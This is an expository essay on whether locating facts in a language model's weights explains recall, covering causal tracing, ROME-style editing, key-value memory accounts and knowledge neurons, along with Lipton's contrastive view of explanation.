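# Does locating stored facts in a neural network's weights explain what the model recalls?

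## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored in a network?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", it will usually continue with "Seattle", and it can do so without consulting a website or a database. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have tried to find the part of the network that a particular fact like this depends on. This is usually called localisation. In the best-known attempt, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that factual associations in the GPT models they studied correspond to a localised computation that a researcher can edit directly.

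The word "stores" suggests that a fact is kept in the network like an entry in a written record, or like an engram, the physical trace of a memory in a brain. It also suggests that finding the fact explains its recall. A storage account is an explanation that cites what a system keeps and where. Whether localisation supports such an account depends on what researchers have found inside the network, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the network turns a prompt into an answer.

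### From prompt to answer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes it for readers without a technical background. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the prompt receives a vector, a long list of numbers that at first reflects only the token and its position in the prompt. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model often used in this research, has 32 layers.

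Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, so that the vector at "Needle" can take in the preceding "Space". The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms the vector there on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it works on; both add to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

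Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP layer. Each token thus has a representation that gains information from layer to layer. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares this representation to a bank of sliders, one for each property the model can represent. The attention and MLP layers push these sliders up or down.

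After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position, "of", to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "Seattle" has the highest probability, a model set to pick the most likely token prints "Seattle", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The answer is computed several tokens after the building's name, so the model has to move information about the building to that later position. In GPT-style models, a position can't use information from later positions. The vector at "Needle" therefore contains nothing about the words "is in the city of", and the MLP layers add the same information about the Space Needle there whether the sentence continues with a question about its city or its height.

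Most research on recall uses facts simple enough to split into three parts: an entity (the Space Needle), a relation (located in) and an attribute (Seattle). *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses these terms. Many other papers, including the one by Meng and colleagues, call the entity the "subject" and the attribute the "object". Philosophers of memory, however, use "subject" for the person or system that remembers. Because both uses appear in the same debate, "entity" is the safer word for the thing a fact is about, and "rememberer" for whoever recalls it.

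### Weights and activations

A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. After training, the weights stay the same for every question. The network computes activations afresh for each text it processes. The vectors in the previous section are activations, and the matrices that act on them consist of weights.

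If a trained model links the Space Needle to Seattle, that link is in its weights even while the model is processing a soup recipe. Beckmann calls such links standing dispositions, which the right trigger can activate. He suggests that they may correspond to what philosophers call dispositional beliefs, as opposed to occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. However, researchers mostly learn about the weights through the activations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the weights encode a feature (an internal representation of some entity or property), while the activations show that the model has it.

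That makes it easy to report evidence about activations as evidence about weights. Meng and colleagues intervened on activations in one part of their paper, then changed weights in another part to test what the activations had suggested. Hochman and colleagues intervened on activations only. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", replaced the vectors at the entity's position in some layers with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and looked for the smallest set of layers that still had to process "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German". Because the model needed several layers, they concluded that the fact is spread over the weights of several layers. But by their own account, a layer may be necessary because it extracts part of the attribute from the weights, prepares the representation so that a later layer can extract it, or converts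 an extracted value into a usable form. A layer that only prepares or converts would count as necessary even if its weights stored nothing about Merkel.

Information can be present in a network's activations without influencing its answer. Millière and Buckner point out that decoding information from activations shows only a correlation, and that it takes an intervention to show that the network relies on that information. For example, *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that information about the entity is available at the entity's own position from the earliest layers but begins to control the output only much later, once it has reached the final position.

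### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a model has stored the location of the Space Needle may mean any of the following:

- The model can produce the fact. Given a suitable prompt, it answers "Seattle".
- Something in the weights makes that possible, and it concerns the Space Needle in particular.
- That something sits in an identifiable place, such as the MLP layers in a certain stretch of the network.
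- Citing the place explains why the model answered as it did.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Producing a fact needs a definition, since a model may answer one prompt and fail another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. For each question, they sample eight answers and calculate the share that are right among those that are clearly right or wrong. A model "encodes" a fact if that share exceeds one half on at least one of two tasks that recreate the passage in which the fact originally appeared. It "knows" the fact if the share exceeds one half on all four of a set of ordinary questions, which vary in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test but, when answering directly, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Both measures are behavioural. "Encoded" here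 means that the model produced the fact under the most favourable conditions. Inferring from this that something is stored in the weights is reasonable when the answer is hard to guess.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact if the answer is easy to guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The weights produce the answer in both cases, but in the second they need not hold anything about Lindgren. To test for such guessing, Saynova and colleagues invented names, so that no model could have memorised anything about the people, and still got thousands of confident completions. They also examined the standard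 test set of 1,209 facts on which Meng and colleagues had based their conclusions about the model GPT-2 XL. They judged 510 likely to rest on such shortcuts and 365 to be too obscure for the model to have memorised.

Even if the weights do hold something about the entity, it may not be stored in a single place. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the entity's representation had to pass through about five layers on average, often not adjacent, before the attribute was available. For roughly 80% of the facts, they found a second, deeper set of layers that could also make the attribute available when the experiment forced the model to use it. They do not know whether the model ever uses these deeper layers this way in normal operation. Given the limits described above, their evidence counts against a single location but does not rule one out. The location also differs between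 models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT models but finds the largest effects in the attention modules of another model.

In at least one kind of network, the location of the stored facts is certain because it was built in. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes transformers with a purpose-built MLP that holds a table of books and their authors. Replacing this block with one that holds a different table worsened the model's performance on the other words in the sentences ("the", "author", "of") by only about 3%. Whether the location explains the model's answer depends on what one wants to know about the answer. When such a model names an author, the block explains why it names that author rather than another. It does not explain why the model produces an author's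 name at that point in the sentence, rather than "the" or a full stop, because the rest of the network handles the sentence and continues to do so after the swap.

### A test for explanation

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton built an account of explanation on this sort of dependence. In *Making a Difference*, he observes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. He thinks this is because many why-questions are contrastive, meaning they have the form "why this rather than that?", and a cause that answers the question for one alternative may not answer it for another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but not why the famine is in India rather than in another country with the same drought. India's lack of food reserves might explain that. On Lipton's view, explaining a contrast requires citing a cause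 that made the difference, typically one that is present where the effect occurred and has no counterpart where it did not.

Not all philosophers accept that every explanation is contrastive. Shan reviews the dispute in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, using the example of copper that burns green. "Why did it burn green?" might ask why it burned green rather than yellow, or why it burned green rather than not burning at all. Critics reply that someone may want to know the mechanism behind the green flame without having another colour in mind. They may be right, and most interpretability research looks for mechanisms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts only causal-mechanistic explanations as valid in the field and lists explanation by purpose as a separate kind. But contrasts can still serve as a test even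 if some explanations are not contrastive. The test assumes only that a cause can explain one contrast without explaining another, and Lipton's examples are hard to read in any other way.

Neural networks suit the test unusually well. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare the same instance with and without the effect, but that in practice people use a similar instance instead. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change a single activation or weight between runs.

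Suppose first that a model answers "Seattle" when prompted for the Space Needle's location. A storage account can explain well why it answers Seattle rather than Paris, because the weights would link the Space Needle to Seattle and not to Paris. But the model may also link the tower to 1962, the year it opened. In that case, the words "in the city of" in the prompt explain why it answers Seattle rather than 1962. The stored link to Seattle, like the oxygen, is necessary for the answer but doesn't explain this contrast.

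If the model answers "Portland", training may have left it with a false association, in which case the weights explain why it said Portland rather than Seattle. Beckmann allows for this, and it is one of his reasons for speaking of "feature recall" instead of "factual recall". But the same model may answer "Seattle" when the question comes up in another context. If so, the correct link was present both times, and locating it explains neither the wrong answer nor the right one.

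A model may also decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is the current edition. At its highest setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers the rest. It therefore gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it does not get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, that share is 4%. A missing link to Seattle would explain why a model did not say "Seattle", but not why it said that it did not know instead of guessing "Portland", and the two models evidently differ greatly in how often they guess.

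The idea that a fact is stored in the weights is hardest to defend when a model gives the right answer to only one wording of a question. If the model answers "Seattle" to one sentence but not to another, the contents of the weights alone cannot explain the difference, because the weights are identical in both runs. A defender of storage can say that the model uses different weights for the two sentences, but that is a claim about how the model gets from question to answer as well as about where the fact is stored. Such cases may be uncommon in recent models, at least for plain rewording. Across 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between questions close to the source text and natural rephrasings of them. Reversing a question matters more. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played their first gig, but fail to say which famous band played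 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

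## How does causal tracing locate a fact, and what does it measure?

Causal tracing is the method behind the best-known claims about where a language model stores facts. A researcher corrupts the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one internal state at a time and records which ones bring the right answer back. Many papers call the method activation patching, a name that also covers several close variants.

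### Three runs

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researcher saves all the activations. In the noised run, the researcher adds random numbers to the entity's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Meng and colleagues drew these numbers from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, enough to obscure the name. The other words stay intact, so the prompt still indicates that the answer is a city. The last run starts from the same noised input, but the researcher replaces the activation at one token position and one layer with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as normal.

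The effect of the restored state is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{effect} = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised entity, restored state}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised entity})$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) work through the Space Needle prompt with GPT-J. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring a state in the noised run raised the probability to 0.601, that state's effect would be 0.600. Full recovery would be an effect of 0.922. Because the gap between the clean and noised probabilities varies between facts, Hase and colleagues also divide each effect by that gap, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

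The prompt has nine tokens because the model splits "Needle" in two. A complete map of positions and layers therefore has 9 × 28 = 252 cells, and each cell needs a separate run. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists among the method's limits that it handles one fact at a time and requires extensive computation for each.

A researcher can restore the whole vector at a position in a given layer, or only what that layer's MLP or attention added to it. The whole vector carries everything that earlier layers have contributed, but a single contribution is small. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one layer's MLP contribution had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. In their maps of MLP layers, the value plotted at layer 15 is the effect of restoring layers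 11 to 20 together. A high value there is evidence about the group, but it does not establish what any single layer does.

### The 2022 result

Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and repeated each noised run ten times with fresh noise. The noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the entity's name recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss.

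Effects were high in two regions. The "late site" lies in the last layers at the final token. High effects were expected there because the model's answer is computed from the last vector, so restoring that vector is bound to restore the answer. The "early site", which was the new finding, lies in the middle layers at the last token of the entity's name, several words before the model has to produce the answer. The contributions of MLP layers at this site had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the late site.

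Meng and colleagues then restored vectors at the early site while keeping the MLP contributions at that position at their noised values. Restoration lost its effect in the lowest layers but mostly kept it in higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. Restoring a clean vector in the lower layers therefore seems to help only because later MLP layers process it, and this processing seems to be complete by the upper layers.

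Based on these results, they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that identifies the entity and add properties memorised in training, and that attention in higher layers copies these properties to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. They tested the idea by rewriting a weight matrix in one of these layers.

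Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages, and Meng and colleagues document some of this variation. For "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame". In another case no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model apparently guessed from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. Choosing the best window of MLP layers for each fact separately raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best window on the average map. Part of that difference comes from picking the highest of many noisy values, but it would also arise if different facts depended on different places. Hase and colleagues found such differences in GPT-J,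 where many of the 652 facts they traced had their peak in layers such as 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that popular editing methods change (layers 4–9).

### From activations to weights

Causal tracing tests a network's internal representations without changing its weights. An appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces it as a way to identify where a network stores facts, but later says that it helps to identify which parts of the representation are sufficient to retrieve the right output. Only the second description follows from the procedure. Hase and colleagues treat the effect as an estimate of how much information a vector contains about the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* instead classifies causal tracing as a method that relies almost wholly on use, rather than information, to decide what a network represents. The two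 views are compatible, because a vector scores highly if it contains something that the remaining layers can turn into the answer.

The restored vector may not contain the answer itself. The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so restoring a clean vector at the end of "Space Needle" in one of the first layers may only identify the building again, leaving later layers to supply "Seattle". A high effect in that layer would then show where the model recognises the entity, not where it stores the attribute. The experiment with frozen MLP layers addresses this problem by separating vectors whose effect still depends on the middle MLP layers from those whose effect no longer does. It is the best evidence from tracing that the model needs these layers to get from the name to the answer.

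These MLP layers, like the layers that Hochman and colleagues found necessary, might only prepare or convert the vector rather than read out a stored fact. When Saynova and colleagues traced facts that a model had probably memorised, they found the usual role for MLP layers in the middle of the network. When the model was guessing or using a shortcut, the critical MLP layers were late ones at the final token. The early site therefore seems to distinguish recall from guesswork. But the mid-layer MLPs also mattered in 1,000 sampled Wikipedia sentences that open with an entity and do not continue with a fact, so the early site may have as much to do with processing a familiar name as with looking up a particular attribute.

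Tracing also may not show which component inside a layer is responsible. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) first restored the output of a whole layer of experts at the final token, then the contributions of single experts. In a Qwen3 model that uses eight of 128 experts at a time, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight, the expert they had singled out did worse than the other active one, and only the pair the model had selected did better than comparable pairs. Restoring the whole layer worked in both models and could not have revealed this difference. Lu and colleagues note that even their finer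 measurements do not identify where knowledge is stored.

An effect measured for one component may also change when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that intervening on one component at a time generally can't detect this. They analysed an idealised case in which each component's output is a linear function of the previous one's, and considered every relationship between the components and the answer that a cubic polynomial can describe. Single interventions leave 30% of the dimensions of that class untested when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. The measured change was small in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small. When Kadu and colleagues changed one attention head (a unit of an attention layer), another head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median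 run. That circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to the recall of stored facts.

Even a perfectly reliable map would explain only some aspects of a model's answer. The clean and noised runs share the same weights and the same relation ("is in the city of"), but differ in whether the model can recognise the entity. Tracing therefore addresses why the model outputs "Seattle" for the Space Needle rather than whatever it would output for an entity it can't identify. It explains much less about why the model outputs "Seattle" rather than a date such as "1962", because the words that rule out a date are intact in both runs.

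### How the settings change the map

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) varied three choices on which earlier papers differed: how to damage the input, how to measure recovery, and how many layers to restore together.

A researcher can also replace the entity with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with replacement was barely noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

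Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, because noisy embeddings never occur in training and a model may process them abnormally. Their evidence comes from the circuit with John and Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer directed on average 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that influence them repaired the output fully after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had found much the same pattern with other kinds of noise, though with smaller effects, but changing the kind of noise is a weaker test than using none.

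The two methods may also give different results because they remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous structure in a European capital, and so isolates what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise removes nearly everything about the entity, so some of the high peak under noise could come from restoring general information about what kind of thing the sentence describes.

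Recovery can be measured as a probability or as a difference between logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference compares the right answer with a rival, such as "Paris" with "Rome". When Zhang and Nanda used replacement, the total effect at the last token of the entity's name was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratio fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so by logit difference the last token mattered less than the middle ones. The special status of the last token, a central part of the 2022 result, therefore depends partly on the measure. Probability also can't drop below zero, so when the damage has already pushed it close to zero, it misses components that work against the right answer.

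Restoring a window of several layers together also inflates the peaks. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of three, five and ten MLP layers, then compared each joint effect with the sum of the effects of the same layers restored one by one. In the original setting, which corrupts with noise and measures probability, the joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed ones. Layers restored singly had only a weak peak, at layer 15. The restored window may keep noise from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them performs alone. If the second explanation is right, the effect is real but belongs to the group, and it would be a mistake to ask which layer holds the fact.

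### One fact, several wordings

If the peak of a map marked the place of a fact, it should stay put when the question changes its wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried this on GPT-2 XL, with prompts that all led the model to "Paris":

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
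| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Tracing the Space Needle fact pointed to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with two others. Benz and colleagues present these as exploratory cases from a demonstration of their software. They note that the results tend to fall in the same region of the network, but not on a single layer.

The first and third prompts in the table both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Later words can't affect earlier positions in GPT-2 XL, so every activation at the entity's position is identical in the two clean runs. The peak's shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from what happens at the later words or from chance differences in the noise, not from how the model stores or retrieves information at the entity's position. This makes the peak a poor guide to where in the region the fact is stored.

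After a larger change in the question, researchers may find no consistent location, even if the model's answers are consistent. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used interventions related to causal tracing on two ways of eliciting the current year. The indirect way used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which a model continues with "was". The year at which the model switches to the present or future tense indicates which year it treats as the present. In OLMo2-7B, this behaviour resembled factual recall: at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, they could change the tense by replacing a single component of the vector. The direct way was to ask for the year. After instruction training, the model answered 2023 to all ten versions of that question, but van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent causal pathway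 behind the answers.

### Other models and other inputs

Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, except that attention in the first layers at the entity's last token mattered more. They suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that the models, having fewer layers, might have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two. The second explanation matters for any study that reports facts in the attention layers, because restoring what attention contributed at "Needle" also restores what it brought over from "Space". This could repair the answer even if the attention weights held no fact about the tower.

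*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 models on 100 facts each. Most GPT and LLaMA models fitted the 2022 pattern, but restoring activations pointed to early attention in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Severing layers gave a different result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. When the researchers set outputs to zero across five layers at a time, early attention again proved important. They trust this last test more, arguing that information can bypass a severed attention layer. But the tests also measure different things, so a component can pass one and fail another. Restoring shows whether a component's output is enough to repair the answer, severing shows whether the repair has to pass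 through that component, and zeroing shows whether the model does worse without it.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also traced a Qwen model, the 7B version of Qwen2.5. They found the main early effect in the MLP layers and a smaller one in attention. The two studies suggest that Qwen models have an additional attention effect more than a wholly different way of recalling facts. Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Two such models, LLaDA and Dream, had the same early site in the MLP layers at the entity's last token. Their peaks were lower and more spread out, even when the comparison included only facts on which both kinds of model were equally confident. This is good evidence that the early site does not depend on learning to predict text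 from left to right.

Results for multilingual models are mixed. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English prompts. Within each model, the maps were similar across languages. At the late site, both attention and MLP layers mattered, unlike in GPT-2 XL. Fierro and colleagues relied mainly on logits because probability exaggerated the importance of some tokens, as Zhang and Nanda had warned.

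A model that accepts both text and speech can receive the same question in two forms without any change to its weights, which comparisons between models don't allow. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced SpiritLM, a model of this kind built on Llama 2. Written prompts reproduced the usual map almost exactly. With synthesised recordings of the prompts, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, although the early site was still faintly visible. Modica and colleagues can't rule out that errors in matching sounds to words caused this difference. If the difference is genuine, it has to come from how the input reaches the stored information.

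*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both the early and late sites in every language model tested, using an approximate form of causal tracing. In LLaVA-style models, which attach an image processor to an existing language model, only the late site was active when a picture replaced the entity's name. The proposed explanation is that these models can't properly use their language model's recall pathway. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accept images, showed both sites for pictures as well as names.

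## How can a weight matrix hold a fact?

Causal tracing suggests that certain MLP layers are essential when a GPT model processes an entity's name. It doesn't explain how a grid of numbers could contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The standard answer is that an MLP layer is a memory that links keys to values. Some researchers treat each neuron as a separate memory, while others think each fact is spread over a whole matrix.

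### Each neuron as a memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write this as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position, and each row of $K$ is a key. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with each key (the sum of the products of matching entries), and $f$ turns negative results into zero. The result for each key is the activation of one neuron. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by its value, the matching row of $V$, and outputs the sum. On this reading, a neuron's key determines which texts activate it, and its value determines what it adds to the output.

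Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top token matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

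Few of these patterns resemble facts about particular entities, and a layer's output rarely depends on a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

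### A memory made of four numbers

Meng and colleagues use an older model, the linear associative memory, which dates from 1972. They apply it only to the second matrix of the MLP layer. For them, the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations that enters this matrix, so it consists of activations, whereas a key in the sense of Geva and colleagues consists of weights. The value is the vector that the matrix produces from that pattern. The simplest way to store a set of pairs is to multiply each value by its key, which gives a matrix, and add up the matrices:

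$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$$

Two facts and two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let the first fact have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 1), and the second the key (0.8, −0.6) and the value (1, −1). Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\-0.2 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

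Multiplying $W$ by the first key gives (0.84 + 0.16, −0.12 + 1.12) = (1, 1). Multiplying it by the second gives (1, −1). Recall is exact because both keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Perpendicular keys have a dot product of zero, so neither retrieves any of the other's value.

Yet every weight in the matrix holds part of both facts. The 1.4 in the top left corner is 0.6 from the first fact plus 0.8 from the second, and the other three weights are sums of the same kind. If that corner is set to zero, the matrix returns (0.16, 1) for the first key and (−0.12, −1) for the second, so it no longer returns either fact correctly.

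A cue that matches neither key still produces an output. The cue (1, 0) overlaps with the first key by 0.6 and with the second by 0.8, so it returns 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.8 × (1, −1) = (1.4, −0.2), a blend of the two stored values. This blend is also the first column of $W$, which is what the first neuron contributes when it alone is active. A researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would find only such blends and might conclude that the matrix contains neither fact.

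It is nonetheless easy to change one fact. To change the first value from (1, 1) to (1, 3), one adds the difference, (0, 2), multiplied by the first key:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\-0.2 & 1.4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first key now returns (1, 3). The edit changed two of the weights that the second key uses, but the changes cancel for that key (1.2 × 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.6 = 0), so it still returns (1, −1). The edit does change the output for the in-between cue (1, 0), which is now (1.4, 1).

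A matrix can therefore hold a fact without storing it in any specific place, and someone can edit the fact without locating it. The output depends on the key as much as on the weights. A successful edit shows that the editor has the right key and a matrix that the key passes through, but not that the fact was stored in the weights that changed.

### Writing a fact into a real model

The keys in a real model are not perpendicular, so simply adding a new pair would disturb others. Suppose the second key in the example were (1, 0). Its overlap with the first key is 0.6, so the same edit would shift its value by 0.6 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.2). Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), corrects for such overlaps:

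$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$k_*$ is the key of the fact to change, $v_*$ is its new value, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the new value and what the matrix returns now. The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and the covariance term $C = KK^\top$ captures which directions they occupy. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the edit away from those directions. In the example with keys (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), so the edit would leave the second fact unchanged. With the original perpendicular keys, $C$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the simple edit above.

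The derivation assumes that $W$ already maps the old keys to the old values $V$ with the smallest possible total squared error, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding the requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives $\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, which rearranges to the formula. Because $V$ cancels, the edit can be calculated without knowing what the matrix already stores. Meng and colleagues only had to estimate $C$, by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text. A model has far more keys than a matrix has dimensions, so no edit can be perpendicular to all of them, but the formula gives the edit that disturbs them least overall.

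To find $k_*$ for the Space Needle, they put the name after 50 short random texts and averaged the neuron activations at the name's last token. This key doesn't depend on the relation. To find $v_*$, they searched for a vector that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris" when asked for the tower's city, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The value is therefore a vector that this model's later layers turn into "Paris", and it might not produce "Paris" in another model. The association also runs only one way, so changing the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle requires a separate edit.

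A successor method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, it divides the calculated change among several layers, so even a single new fact is spread across them.

### Knowledge neurons and superposition

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact. If every fact were instead spread over a whole matrix, switching off a few neurons should have little effect on any particular fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly across most wordings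 of the same fact, to exclude those that respond to grammar or single words.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing these neurons are more informative. Setting their activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Suppressing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation reduced the probability by only 1.5%. The neurons also responded more to text that expressed the fact. Those for Dublin, for example, were much more active for a sentence calling it Ireland's capital than for one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination.

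The selected neurons evidently matter, but a 29% reduction leaves most of the answer's probability intact, so much of what supports the fact must be elsewhere. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of these neurons may therefore relate more to capitals in general than to Dublin. Dai and colleagues' attempts to rewrite facts through these neurons succeeded only about a third of the time, and later researchers have criticised the proposal on other grounds.

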